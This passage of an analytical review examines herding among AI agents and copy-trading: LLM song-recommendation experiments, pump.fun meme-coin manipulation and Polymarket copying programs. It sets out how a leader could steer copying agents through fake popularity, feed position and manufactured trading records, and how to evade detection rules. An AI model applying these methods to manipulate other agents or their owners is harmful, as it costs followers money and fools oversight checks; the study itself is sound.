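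Every model moved away from its own independent choices in both influence conditions. Average divergence was about nine times that of people in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence. The measure rises much faster than the shares themselves, so a ninefold divergence doesn't mean that nine times as many agents changed their minds. The models differed widely. GPT-5 moved about as far as people did under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, moved more than eight times as far.

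Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were swayed less. The eight other models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Their results also varied nearly twice as much from one world to the next. Models that scored higher on a broad test of ability diverged less. The best current models are stronger than any of these 13, so they may well be harder to sway on a task as simple as this one. Hashemi and colleagues expect the same, but they warn that harder tasks, social pressure or incentives to conform could make models easier to sway.

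### How much the first 30 agents mattered

The most useful result for anyone hoping to steer a group concerns the first 30 agents in each world, about 4 percent of the total. Hashemi and colleagues compared predictions of which songs would be popular based on each song's popularity in the independent world with predictions based on the first 30 agents' recommendations. The table gives the correlations under strong influence, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second column excludes the first 30 agents from the group being predicted.

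| Population | Match with independent choices | Match with first 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.336 | 0.932 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones almost perfectly, while the model's independent preferences barely predicted them. The first 30 recommendations were the better predictor for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 of them under weak influence. For people, the first 30 participants' choices were the better predictor only under strong influence. When the order of songs was random, later choices had a match of 0.316 with those of the first 30 people, compared with 0.740 for independent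 choices.

The first 30 agents and the later ones ran on the same model and would have agreed to some extent anyway, so a high figure in the last column does not by itself show copying. This probably explains much of GPT-5's score, since its later choices also closely matched its independent ones. The gap between the columns is better evidence of copying, and it averages 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others. There is also direct evidence that early accidents mattered, because each model's eight worlds started out the same but ended up much further apart than two equal groups of agents that had chosen alone.

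### Whether a wrong cascade corrects itself

A leader gains less from its influence if followers soon return to their own judgement. Hashemi and colleagues tested for this using a method van de Rijt had applied to the Music Lab data. They split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half, then checked which was closer to the independent ranking.

In Music Lab, the later half was closer to the independent ranking than the earlier half in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.633 to 0.773 when people saw only the counts, and from 0.575 to 0.660 when the list was also sorted by popularity. The language models did not reliably correct themselves. Some of their worlds moved back towards the independent ranking and others moved further away, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The reasoning models strayed less to begin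 with, but they did not consistently correct themselves either. Longer runs might have shown some recovery.

One possible reason is that popularity affected the models twice. People used the counts to decide what to try and then judged the song for themselves. The models saw the counts again while reading the lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude that songs with an early lead were more likely both to be picked and to be judged favourably. The researchers could read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found mentions of popularity in every log. Hiding the counts while the models read the lyrics would show whether the counts prevented correction, and a platform could easily make that change.

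The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. The people heard music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the models read lyrics and recommended exactly four songs. Hashemi and colleagues say that researchers need to run a matching experiment with people before they can attribute the difference to the models themselves. The comparisons between models are more reliable because every model did the same task.

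Two further checks suggest that the herding was not just a product of the experiment's settings. With less random answers, the non-reasoning models had a slightly higher average divergence, at 1.75 instead of 1.62. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence for all 13 models from 1.19 to 0.75. Agents that look at more options are evidently harder to steer, though still far from immune.

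### Popularity or position

A second experiment with AI agents points to a different cause. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This feed also had 48 items, and agents chose which to endorse. The order changed at random each time an agent looked. Some agents saw no likes, some saw likes that had built up naturally, and some saw like counts that the researchers had planted.

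An item's position in the feed affected agents' choices far more than its likes did. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few items and didn't choose items low in the feed, even those with many likes. Among items near the top, having any likes made an endorsement more likely, but having more likes made no consistent difference.

This conflicts with what Hashemi and colleagues found. When their agents saw no counts, most models picked songs fairly evenly from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favored the top. In the weak-influence condition, the songs appeared in random order, yet every model still herded. Position cannot explain the herding, because no song stayed near the top.

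The results may differ because the tasks do. A model that must choose exactly four titles from a list has a reason to read the whole list, whereas a model reading a feed can endorse the first acceptable items and stop. The choice of models may matter too. Pierucci and colleagues give only a summary of an unpublished study, without naming the models or reporting the number of agents, so the song experiment deserves more weight for now. The feed result is still plausible, since it fits what Barton and colleagues found about trading agents and their list of top gainers.

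The disagreement matters because it changes what a manipulator would have to fake. If popularity itself moves agents, fake recommendations are enough. If position is what counts, fake likes beyond the first help only when they lift the item up the page, and the manipulator gains most by controlling the ranking. Pierucci and colleagues warn of this attack. On a leaderboard, popularity and position usually go together because profits or followers determine an account's position, so a leader that inflated either would benefit whichever explanation is right.

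### When herding shrinks

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate human society, poses a broader challenge. Its name comes from the initials of six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and remember what has happened. The instructions should not push them towards the expected result, the agents should not be able to guess what the experiment is about, and the researchers should compare the outcome with real human data. About 91 percent of the studies broke at least one of these rules. Given the studies' instructions, six leading models identified the purpose of the experiment 65 percent of the time.

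The auditors then repeated five experiments, including Cho and colleagues' study of herding. In the original, a model answered a multiple-choice question after reading a line giving the number of other agents, all invented, that had picked each option. The auditors replaced the line with a conversation in which other agents argued for a particular answer, so the model had to work out what the group thought. Across 2,152 questions, GPT-4o mini changed its answer much less readily, and in some conditions the herding disappeared. The odds of a change differed between the two designs by a factor of about 1.5.

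This is good evidence that herding depends on how a model learns what others think, but weaker evidence that agents on real platforms would not herd. Platforms such as AI-Trader and ClawHub show agents the kind of number that the auditors removed, such as a count of subscribers or downloads. The original design is therefore more realistic for an agent choosing a leader from a ranking.

The song experiment also avoids the main fault that the auditors found in the herding study, because its counts came from real choices by earlier agents. It does break the rule on memory, since each agent acted only once. A model might also have recognised the famous Music Lab experiment and behaved as the published results would suggest. That would be a serious problem for a study of human behaviour, but the auditors exempt research that asks only how a group of machines behaves. A follower that herds because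 it recognises a textbook situation still loses its owner's money, though it might herd less in a situation it did not recognise.

Other studies that Hashemi and colleagues review suggest that this weakness will be hard to train away. Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models were harmed more when other agents agreed on a wrong answer than they were helped when other agents agreed on a right one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways of reducing conformity in 23 models and found that making a model more resistant to mistaken peers generally made it less likely to learn from correct ones. A follower with that kind of resistance would be safer from a dishonest leader but would gain less from an honest one.

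### A leader with something to gain

None of these experiments includes a leader who profits from being followed. The agents in the song experiment had no stake in which song won. Researchers planted the likes in the news feed to measure their effect, and the agents that argued for a wrong answer in the herding experiment earned nothing by succeeding. Even the fake agents in the cascade models follow a fixed rule and cannot wait for the best moment to act.

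Two studies that Hashemi and colleagues cite come closer. Wu and colleagues (2025) made some options on a simulated question-and-answer site look more popular than they were, and found that models shifted towards them. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that a small group of agents that never changed its position could overturn a convention that the rest of the population had adopted. Both results suggest that a determined minority could steer a group of models, but neither shows what the minority would have to give up or whether it would benefit overall.

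The followers also had nothing to lose from a bad song recommendation, and each agent in the song experiment acted only once, so it had no chance to notice that the crowd had misled it. A trading agent that loses money on copied trades could stop copying, or its owner could stop it. The agents also saw only totals, not who had made the earlier choices. A follower on a leaderboard sees a named account with a record of profits, which could make it either more trusting or more careful. Each population ran on a single model, and a mixture of models might be harder to influence as a group.

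A direct test could use the song experiment with small changes. One agent would earn a reward each time a later agent recommended a particular song, and could pay to add recommendations at any time. Later agents would act more than once, and would lose money by recommending songs that few agents had favoured in the independent world. Varying the price of an added recommendation would show how low it must be for steering to be profitable, and whether reasoning models make steering too expensive to be worth trying.

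## Meme-coin wallets that exploit the bots copying them

Unlike the agents in the song experiment, a leader on pump.fun can profit from its followers. The site runs on the Solana blockchain, which records every trade. Ding, Luo and Xu (2025), in *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, studied meme coins partly because the coins have no earnings or products behind them, so no business news can move a price and be mistaken for manipulation.

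Anyone can create a coin on pump.fun for free by uploading an image and choosing a name, and by July 2025 users had created 11 million. Most attract very few traders, and half of the coins that Ding and colleagues sampled had nine or fewer. People who want to buy the rare successful coin early often copy the trades of a wallet that seems to have done so before. GMGN, a site that tracks meme coins, ranks prominent wallets by their returns or number of trades and lets users copy one with one click. Luo and colleagues call copy trading the dominant way into these markets, though they don't give a figure for how many buyers do it.

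### The bonding curve and the imitation penalty

A buyer on pump.fun trades with a program rather than with another person. The program sets the price using a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase and lowers it with each sale. The formula keeps X times Y constant, where X is an amount of SOL (Solana's currency) and Y is a number of tokens (units of the coin). Buying tokens reduces Y, so the buyer must put in enough SOL to bring the product back up.

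Suppose X is 30 SOL and Y is 1,000 tokens, so their product is 30,000. A leader buys 100 tokens, leaving 900. X must rise to 30,000 / 900, or 33.33, so the leader pays 3.33 SOL. When a follower buys another 100, X must rise to 30,000 / 800, or 37.50, so the follower pays 4.17 SOL. The leader then sells, and the follower sells after that.

| Step | Tokens before | Tokens after | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
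| Leader buys 100 | 1,000 | 900 | Pays 3.33 |
| Follower buys 100 | 900 | 800 | Pays 4.17 |
| Leader sells 100 | 800 | 900 | Receives 4.17 |
| Follower sells 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Receives 3.33 |

The leader gains 25 percent and the follower loses 20 percent, although they bought and sold the same number of tokens. The imitation penalty, measured as the difference between their returns, is 45 percentage points.

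These amounts of SOL are realistic, because pump.fun's curve also starts at 30 SOL, but with about 1.073 billion tokens instead of 1,000. The 30 SOL exist only in the formula. Nobody has deposited them, so the program can pay sellers only what buyers have put in. Before fees, any profit a trader makes therefore comes from other traders' losses. Once buyers have deposited 85 SOL, the coin moves to an ordinary crypto exchange. By then the price is almost 15 times what it was at launch.

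Luo and colleagues prove that a follower on such a curve always earns a lower return than its leader. If the leader buys d tokens when the curve has Y, and the follower then buys the same number:

**follower's cost / leader's cost = Y / (Y − 2d)**

The ratio is always above 1, and in the example it is 1.25. By the same reasoning, the follower receives less than the leader for every sale.

The proof assumes a single follower that copies every trade immediately and in the same number of tokens, with nobody trading in between. It also assumes that the leader would make the same trades without a follower. A leader that times its sale to exploit the follower breaks this assumption, but it sells first, so the follower still does worse.

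The theorem compares two returns and does not imply that the follower loses money. If outsiders bought 200 more tokens before the leader sold, the leader would gain 114 percent and the follower 29 percent. The follower breaks even, before fees, if outsiders buy 100 tokens, the same number that the leader sells. Staking less offers little protection, because the leader's own trades move the price. In the original example, a follower with a tiny stake would still lose about 19 percent.

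The leader profits more when it has more followers, and followers who trade earlier do better than those who trade later. Suppose three followers buy 100 tokens each, one after another, and sell in the same order once the leader has sold. The leader gains 114 percent, the first follower gains 29 percent, the second loses 22 percent and the third loses 53 percent. A fast copying bot can therefore profit from slower ones, even when the leader is exploiting the followers as a group.

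### How a leader hides its purchases and fakes a crowd

pump.fun labels the creator's wallet and lists the largest holders of each coin. Followers can therefore see when a creator has bought a lot of its own coin, and stay away. To get around this, Luo and colleagues explain, a leader sets up new wallets before the launch and sends SOL to each. When it creates the coin, a program has these wallets buy within the same block. The wallets are sybil accounts, but on the coin's page they look like several strangers who all liked it at once. After enough followers have bought, the leader sells from all the wallets.

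In a slower version, the wallets buy over several blocks, and their money may first pass through other wallets, which makes them harder to connect. Ding and colleagues point out that this is risky for the leader, because other people's programs may buy the cheapest tokens first.

Providers rent out or sell bots for hiding a leader's purchases and for faking the trades and comments that attract other buyers. Customers can run the bots through the messaging app Telegram, so a leader doesn't need to write the software.

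Both research teams searched 6,000 coins for signs of these practices, using nearly identical rules. The shares in the table come from Ding and colleagues, who weighted their sample to represent all of pump.fun.

| Pattern | Sign that the researchers looked for | Share of coins |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden purchases at launch | A wallet other than the creator's buys in the block that creates the coin | 24% |
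| Sniping | A wallet other than the creator's buys in the next five blocks, about two seconds | 84% |
| Fake trading | A wallet keeps buying and selling identical amounts | 4% |
| Fake comments | A language model classes comments as written by a bot | 26% |

The first rule works because Solana has no public queue of pending transactions. Outsiders can't see a coin before its first block is complete, so anyone who buys in that block almost certainly knew the coin was coming. The missing queue also protects followers from bait aimed at bots that watch pending transactions on other blockchains. The rule misses the slower version, so the true share of coins with hidden purchases is probably above 24 percent. Luo and colleagues have no formula for the slower version and rely instead on the price chart, which they say looks unnaturally regular.

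The rule for sniping is much looser, since it flags anyone with fast software, whether or not they intend to exploit followers.

To detect fake trading, the researchers count how often a wallet makes two consecutive trades of the same size in opposite directions. They divide this count by the net change in the wallet's holdings plus one, and flag any score of about 50 or more. A trader who buys 1,000 tokens, sells them and then buys 500 scores 0.002. A bot that buys and sells the same 1,000 tokens 50 times scores 99.

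People other than a coin's creator also buy through many wallets. For *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) recorded 200,443 pump.fun launches over 88 hours in September 2026 and looked for wallets that repeatedly bought the same coins at nearly the same time. The most active team had 126 wallets and bought into about 5 percent of all launches, usually starting within two seconds. These coins came from 4,496 creators, almost none of whom had exchanged SOL with the team. The team seems to be a large sniping operation that targets other people's coins.

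The source of the team's money was also hard to trace. About 65 percent of its wallets received no direct transfer of SOL during the 88 hours. Of the SOL the team sent out, 97 percent went to addresses that received money from few other senders. Gafarov warns that someone may have funded the wallets earlier, and that coordinated behaviour does not prove a common owner.

### Whether early buying changes a coin or only who profits

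Luo and colleagues compared coins with and without each pattern by how far the price rose from launch to peak and how long the coin then took to lose 90 percent of its liquidity, roughly the money available to pay sellers. Hidden purchases and sniping made little difference to either measure. The researchers conclude that these practices mainly redistribute profit among a coin's traders, from slow buyers to fast ones.

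Ding and colleagues found a larger effect. After accounting for the other patterns, coins with hidden purchases reached higher peaks and had at least 35 percent more traders. The leader's own purchases caused part of the higher peak by pushing the price up the curve. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because coins vary so much that a modest average difference is hard to see. The four patterns together explained only 8 percent of the variation in peak returns.

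Profits are better evidence of redistribution. Creators made an average of $265 per coin with hidden purchases and $104 without. Other traders lost $6.75 each with hidden purchases and $5.27 without. Creators made $54 less when snipers were present, which suggests that the two compete for the same cheap tokens. Creators also started the sell-off in 62 percent of coins with hidden purchases, compared with 48 percent of the rest.

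Gafarov found a similar transfer by tracking how much SOL wallets put into and took out of each coin. Members of known groups took out 0.17 SOL more per coin than other early buyers who had bought similar amounts at similar times. Wallets that bought after the first minute collectively put in 2.34 SOL more than they took out. Selling the tokens they still held would have recovered little of that money. Most of their loss went to the coin's creator, to fees and to early buyers outside the known groups.

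Fast teams may still affect how a coin does at first. Among coins that the 126-wallet team bought, 53 percent reached 20 SOL in deposits, compared with about 21 percent of similar coins, but the team's coins were hardly more likely to reach the ordinary exchange. Gafarov suggests the team may push promising coins to about 20 SOL and then leave, but it could also be good at picking coins that were going to rise anyway.

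None of these studies identified which buyers were bots copying a wallet. Some late buyers may have been copying a wallet, while others may have seen the coin on pump.fun's front page. The data therefore show that early buyers profit from later ones, but not how much of that profit comes from bots that copy wallets.

### How fake activity attracts traders

Bots could be attracted to coins that are already successful instead of causing their success. To test this, Ding and colleagues counted each coin's traders minute by minute for half an hour before and after the first fake trade or comment, then compared the change with that in coins of the same age that never had a bot. Fake trading raised the number of traders by about 98 percent, and fake comments by about 116 percent.

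Ding and colleagues attribute these increases to the bots. Their method gives stronger evidence than a simple comparison of coins, but it can't fully rule out that a leader starts its bots just as interest is picking up.

Creators of coins with fake trading made an average of $556, compared with $124 for other creators. Other traders in those coins also did better, losing $4.47 each compared with $6.37 in coins without fake trading. Ding and colleagues suggest that a bigger crowd spreads the creator's gain over more losing traders and keeps the price up for longer, giving people more chances to sell. The difference for these traders is only weakly significant. The profit figures also lack the minute-by-minute comparison, so profits may be higher because creators use bots on coins that are already doing well.

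Faked growth is especially common among meme coins with high returns. Mongardini and Mei, in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), studied 34,988 meme coins on four blockchains and found signs of it in 83 percent of those that had returned more than 100 percent. The owner of a wallet with several such coins on its record may be good at picking winners or may have faked the coins' growth.

Ding and colleagues studied the trading histories of about 2,450 people who each used one wallet. Only 182 consistently made money, while 830 consistently lost it. Of the winners, 19 percent had created coins and 16 percent had sniped them, compared with about 1 percent of the losers in each case. Ranking traders by past returns therefore favours creators and snipers, whose advantage comes from buying first. A follower can't copy that advantage because it always buys later.

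The winners also often sold first. In coins that never reached the ordinary exchange, they started more than half of the sell-offs that the researchers could trace to someone in the sample. The losers gradually got better at avoiding coins with fake trades and comments, but showed no clear improvement at avoiding coins with hidden purchases.

### Three AI agents that judge whom to copy

Luo and colleagues built a system to help followers choose better. Whenever a wallet first buys a coin, the system predicts whether the wallet will profit from it. Three agents contribute to the prediction, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ends before any of the coins existed.

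- **The wallet agent** looks at the wallet's number of trades, its average return, how much its returns vary and how it did on its last 15 coins.
- **The coin agent** checks for the four patterns of manipulation, reads the comments and examines the price chart.
- **The timing agent** considers how long ago the coin launched, and the price and size of the wallet's purchase.

Each agent's instructions include worked examples that reason step by step to a verdict. The coin agent's example rejects a coin that has hidden purchases at launch, but counts fake trading slightly in a coin's favour because it brings visibility. The system is therefore partly designed to profit from manipulation. One example for the wallet agent wrongly states that returns of 0.12, 0.14, 0.79 and 0.48 all exceed 1.00, although the researchers' rule requires only that they be above zero.

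Each agent answers true or false, and the system uses the probability the model assigned to "true" as that agent's confidence score. It combines the three scores in a weighted average. Luo and colleagues sorted the trades by date, used the first 70 percent for training and the next 15 percent for setting the weights, and tested the system on the last 15 percent. This prevented the system from using later trades to predict earlier ones.

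They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen profitable trade above a randomly chosen unprofitable one. Guessing scores 0.5. The three agents scored about 0.72. XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, did slightly better. A neural network and LASSO, a simple linear model, did worse, and the same agents without worked examples did worst.

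The ranking changed when the researchers calculated returns. Wallets chosen by the three agents made an average of 14 percent per coin, and a follower would have made 3 percent. The wallets chosen by each statistical method also made money, but their followers would have lost money. A method can predict more trades correctly and still earn less because AUC ignores the size of each gain or loss.

Luo and colleagues then removed one agent at a time to see how much each contributed.

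| System | AUC | Return of chosen wallets | Return of followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 0.72 | +14% | +3% |
| Without the timing agent | 0.69 | +10% | +1% |
| Without the coin agent | 0.65 | +8% | −6% |
| Without the wallet agent | 0.64 | +8% | −7% |

The wallet's record mattered most, followed closely by checking the coin. A follower that judged leaders only by record and timing, as someone choosing from a ranking might, would have lost 6 percent per coin.

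### Whether followers would really earn 3 percent

The 3 percent is simulated. Luo and colleagues took the recorded trades of each chosen wallet and used the bonding curve to calculate what a follower would have paid and received. They report no margin of error, so it is hard to tell a small real profit from luck. The calculation also assumes the follower trades immediately after the leader.

Even a short delay could turn the profit into a loss. Gafarov tested a simple rule that bought coins once they reached 10 SOL, and added costs one at a time. The rule made 5.4 percent per trade with no costs and 0.6 percent after fees and an allowance for worse prices. With a delay of one second, it lost 9.9 percent. This rule did not choose wallets to copy, so Luo and colleagues' system may not lose as much from a delay, but even a much smaller loss would erase its 3 percent profit.

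Gafarov also simulated followers that bought as soon as a known group of early buyers appeared. These followers lost between 4 and 11 percent per trade in all 32 versions of the test, and did no better than followers that bought coins at random. By the time the group was visible, its purchases had already raised the price.

Small mistakes in a simulation can make such losses look like profits. In one of Gafarov's tests, the program ignored the SOL that the follower had put into the coin, so it could not price many of the follower's sales. It completed only 40 trades and turned 1 SOL into 1.12. When the program counted the follower's SOL, it completed 332 trades and ended with 0.50 SOL.

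Hindsight is another common source of false profits. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (Gafarov, 2026) identified the best teams of coin creators after the fact and calculated what following them would have earned. In each of the eight periods with a qualifying team, 1 SOL grew on paper, reaching 11.32 SOL in the best period. But 9 of the 19 teams could be recognised only after their last launch, when there was nothing left to copy. Following the other ten would also have made a profit on paper, though the calculation used links between wallets that might have become visible only later. Luo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing on later trades.

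Luo and colleagues' choice of coins may still have inflated their results. Ding and colleagues' sample, which is the same size as theirs and comes from the same data provider, contains equal numbers of coins that failed early, failed later and reached the ordinary exchange. Fewer than 2 percent of all such coins reach the exchange, so Ding and colleagues corrected for this with weights. If Luo and colleagues tested their system on the same sample without weights, it had a far higher share of successful coins to choose from than a real follower would.

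The result also covers only a single follower. If many people used the system, it would send them all to the same wallets at once, and those who bought last would pay the most. In the earlier example, three followers lost an average of 23 percent, compared with 20 percent for one.

The system predicts whether the leader will profit, not whether its followers will, so a leader that makes its money by selling to followers counts as a correct choice. The coin agent's checks may exclude some of these leaders, but avoiding them is not part of the system's goal.

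Luo and colleagues tested the system on past trades by people who didn't know about it. A trader who knew about it could easily evade several of its rules. Varying trade amounts slightly would hide fake trading from the score, and spreading purchases over more blocks would get around the rule for hidden purchases at launch.

A leader could also manufacture the trading record that the wallet agent relies on. Suppose the leader and follower in the first example belong to the same person. One wallet gains 25 percent and the other loses 20 percent, but the owner pays only the trading fees, which come to 0.15 SOL at pump.fun's rate of 1 percent. Repeating this with 15 coins would cost 2.25 SOL and give the first wallet 15 profits in a row. Anyone who connected the two wallets would see that the owner had made nothing. But the usual way to connect wallets is to follow transfers between them, and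 most wallets in the 126-wallet team had received no visible transfer.

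## What followers of top-ranked accounts earn and can foresee

Followers can lose money even when nobody tries to exploit them. Jia and Sun copied profitable wallets on Polymarket, and Peng checked whether accounts on Hyperliquid showed warning signs before they collapsed. Neither study chose accounts for signs of manipulation, so the results are a rough guide to what an ordinary follower should expect.

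### How few wallets profit, and how many are skilled

Jia and Sun estimated the trading profits of 1,541,104 Polymarket wallets in 2026, up to 17 October. 68.66 percent of the wallets had lost money, while the top 1 percent, or 15,412 wallets, made 89.2 percent of all gains. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found similar concentration across 588 million trades, with the top 1 percent making 76.5 percent of gains. They counted only users who had made a profit, so their top 1 percent is a smaller share of all users.

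With so many wallets, some will have excellent records by luck. To find better candidates for copying, Jia and Sun consider only wallets that, in the previous 180 days, bet on at least 20 events that have since been settled, predicted at least 65 percent of them correctly, and won at least 1.2 times as much as they lost. The wallets must also meet similar conditions over 90 days and must rarely have bet on both sides of the same event.

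A wallet could still pass by luck, since someone guessing coin flips would get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13 percent of the time. Buying likely outcomes is an even easier way to reach a high win rate. A share that costs 90 cents should win about nine times in ten, though it should earn nothing on average. Of the wallets whose buying prices Jia and Sun could classify, 40 percent tended to buy at high prices.

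A better test gives each bet its own chance of success, based on its price, and checks whether the wallet won more often than those chances predict. It must also account for bets that succeed or fail together. A wallet that backs one party in ten states may win all ten because of a single correct guess. Jia and Sun tried the test on simulated wallets, where they knew which ones had real skill. Without accounting for links between bets, between 12.5 and 39.4 percent of the wallets labelled skilled were merely lucky, but this fell below 1 percent once the links were handled correctly. They don't report how many real wallets pass.

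ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* describes a study of 1.7 million accounts in which researchers at London Business School and Yale classed 3.14 percent of users as skilled winners. Only 12 percent of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. Someone who copied one of these accounts at random would have about a one in eight chance of picking a skilled trader, though an account can also fail such a test because it has made too few bets.

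Some skilled traders seem to stay skilled. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a test that classed 54,477 Polymarket accounts as skilled. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44 percent passed again on a separate set, compared with roughly 10 percent of skilled mutual-fund managers in published studies. But the skilled accounts include arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related bets, and traders who react quickly to scheduled news. A follower who copies only half of an arbitrage, or reacts to the news a minute later, may earn nothing.

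### Whether last week's profit predicts next week's

A leaderboard is useful to followers only if profitable accounts stay profitable. Jia and Sun tested whether they do, using 3,207 pairs of consecutive weeks from 1,088 candidate wallets. The odds of making a profit in the second week were 2.63 times as high for wallets that made one in the first week as for wallets that didn't. For example, if an unprofitable wallet had a 40 percent chance of making a profit the next week, a profitable one would have about a 64 percent chance.

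Much of this advantage disappears when cases where the wallet had exactly zero profit the week before are left out. Jia and Sun measured their forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a profitable week as 1 and any other week as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting a 50 percent chance scores 0.25. Using the previous week's profit and the wallet's trading activity improved the score by 8.6 percent, from 0.2493 to 0.2278. Without the zero-profit cases, the best forecast improved the score by less than 1 percent, from 0.2480 to 0.2459.

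Wallets with zero profit were probably idle, and an idle wallet is likely to stay idle. Its profit is therefore easy to forecast, but the forecast doesn't help a follower decide which active wallet will do well. Weekly profit also included changes in the value of unsettled bets, so one long bet could produce several good weeks in a row. Akey and colleagues likewise found only modest persistence from month to month, and warn that it may come from how the sample was selected.

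How often a wallet trades is more predictable than whether it profits. Of the wallets that Jia and Sun labelled as frequent traders, 89.4 percent kept the label the following week, compared with only 34.8 percent of those labelled as favouring cheap, unlikely outcomes. A follower who chooses a leader for its success with long shots may soon be copying a different kind of bet.

Evidence of lasting skill is stronger in narrower tasks. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates skill at predicting whether an event will happen from skill at predicting when. Almost no Polymarket account had the first skill, but 1.4 to 3.8 percent of the 13,241 accounts tested had the second. Of the accounts that did significantly well on timing in the earlier half of the data, 22.5 percent did so again in the later half, compared with 9.0 percent of other accounts.

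### A copying program that limits its price and size

Jia and Sun then built the copying program described earlier, which bets $1 at a time and pays at most 5 cents a share more than the leader did. It checks for new trades every two seconds. Because leaders often buy in small steps, it combines purchases of the same outcome made within 30 seconds and ignores them if they total less than $10.

From the remaining purchases, the program picks out those that suggest the leader is unusually confident, such as a purchase more than twice the leader's typical size or one that increases an existing position by at least half. It can also copy purchases by wallets with a good enough record, and some by wallets with too little history to judge.

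The program buys only at prices from 5 cents to just under 95 cents, and its orders are "fill or kill", so the exchange must fill the whole order at once or cancel it. This stops the program from buying after the price has risen too far. In the simulation, 430 of its 713 orders failed. Some of those failures will have saved money, but the limit also tends to exclude trades where the price rose quickly after the leader bought, which may include the leader's best.

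The 5-cent limit is still loose. Suppose a leader pays 40 cents for a share that has a 45 percent chance of paying out $1. The leader can expect to make 5 cents a share, while a follower who pays the maximum of 45 cents can expect to make nothing. Paying even 1 cent more than the leader cuts the expected profit by a fifth.

The program also copied wallets that had not passed the full 180-day and 90-day screen. Jia and Sun list ten leaders whose purchases it copied with real money. All ten had made money in their field over the past month, but four had lost money in it overall. One had made about $35,000 on football in that month but had lost about $2.16 million on it overall, and a leaderboard of recent profits would show only the gain.

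### What the copied trades earned

The program ran in simulation from 13 to 24 October 2026 and with real money from 19 October. The simulation calculated each purchase from the real offers available at the time, including fees. The table gives amounts in dollars, but both versions used digital tokens meant to be worth a dollar each.

| | Simulated | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 283 | 20 |
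| Total spent, with fees | $693.46 | $20.36 |
| Profit or loss | +$44.18 | −$3.04 |
| Paid more than the leader | 201 | 13 |
| Paid about the same | 61 | 5 |
| Paid less | 21 | 2 |
| Average extra cost per share | 1.0 cent | 0.6 cents |

One simulated bet on the price of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, earned $56.07. Without it, the simulation would have lost $11.89. The real-money version never made that bet because a data-quality check blocked it.

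Bet size also made a large difference. The simulated profit came from the first 44 purchases, which made $75.73. These were larger than the rest and must have cost about $10 each, given the total spent. The 239 smaller purchases that followed lost $31.55. If each was for $1, that is about 13 percent of the money staked, close to the roughly 15 percent lost on the real purchases.

The simulation seems to have been fairly accurate. On 18 bets that both versions made and closed, the simulated loss was $3.23 and the real loss was $3.19.

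Copying late explains only part of the real loss. Fees on the 20 purchases came to about 36 cents. The higher prices paid because of the delay cost roughly another 20 cents, judging by the average gap and the number of shares that $20 would buy. Most of the remaining $2.50 or so must have come from the bets themselves, though the program may also have sold at worse prices than its leaders did. A follower with no delay and no fees would probably have lost money too. Twenty bets are too few to show whether the leaders chose badly or were unlucky.

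### Why a follower usually pays more, but not always

Polymarket uses an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose sellers are offering 500 shares at 40 cents, 500 at 41 cents and 1,000 at 43 cents. A leader who buys 800 shares gets 500 at 40 cents and 300 at 41, for an average of 40.4 cents. A follower who then buys 400 gets the last 200 at 41 cents and pays 43 for the rest, for an average of 42.

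If nobody changes their offers in between, the follower can never pay less on average than the leader. Every share still on sale costs at least as much as every share the leader took. The two pay the same only if enough shares are on sale at one price for both of them. For a share that both hold until the bet is settled, Jia and Sun give the difference in profit as:

**leader's profit − follower's profit = (follower's price − leader's price) + (follower's fees − leader's fees)**

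Luo and colleagues proved that a follower on a bonding curve always earns a lower return than the leader. This isn't guaranteed on an order book, where 7 percent of the simulated purchases were cheaper than the leader's. But a lower price doesn't always mean a better trade. In one of the real trades, a leader paid 49.65 cents a share to bet that bitcoin would rise over four hours, and the program later paid 47.83 cents. The price may have fallen because a rise had become less likely.

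In ten sampled trades, the blockchain confirmed the follower's trade 46 to 188 seconds after the leader traded. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers before it records the trade on the blockchain, so the follower's price was set before the confirmation. The true delay was therefore shorter, but Jia and Sun could not measure it.

Followers who place larger trades should expect a wider gap. A $1 purchase is only a few shares, so the best remaining offer can usually fill it. Simmer's copying program for AI agents allows up to $50 a trade by default, and a purchase of that size is more likely to use up the best offer and be filled partly at the next, higher-priced one.

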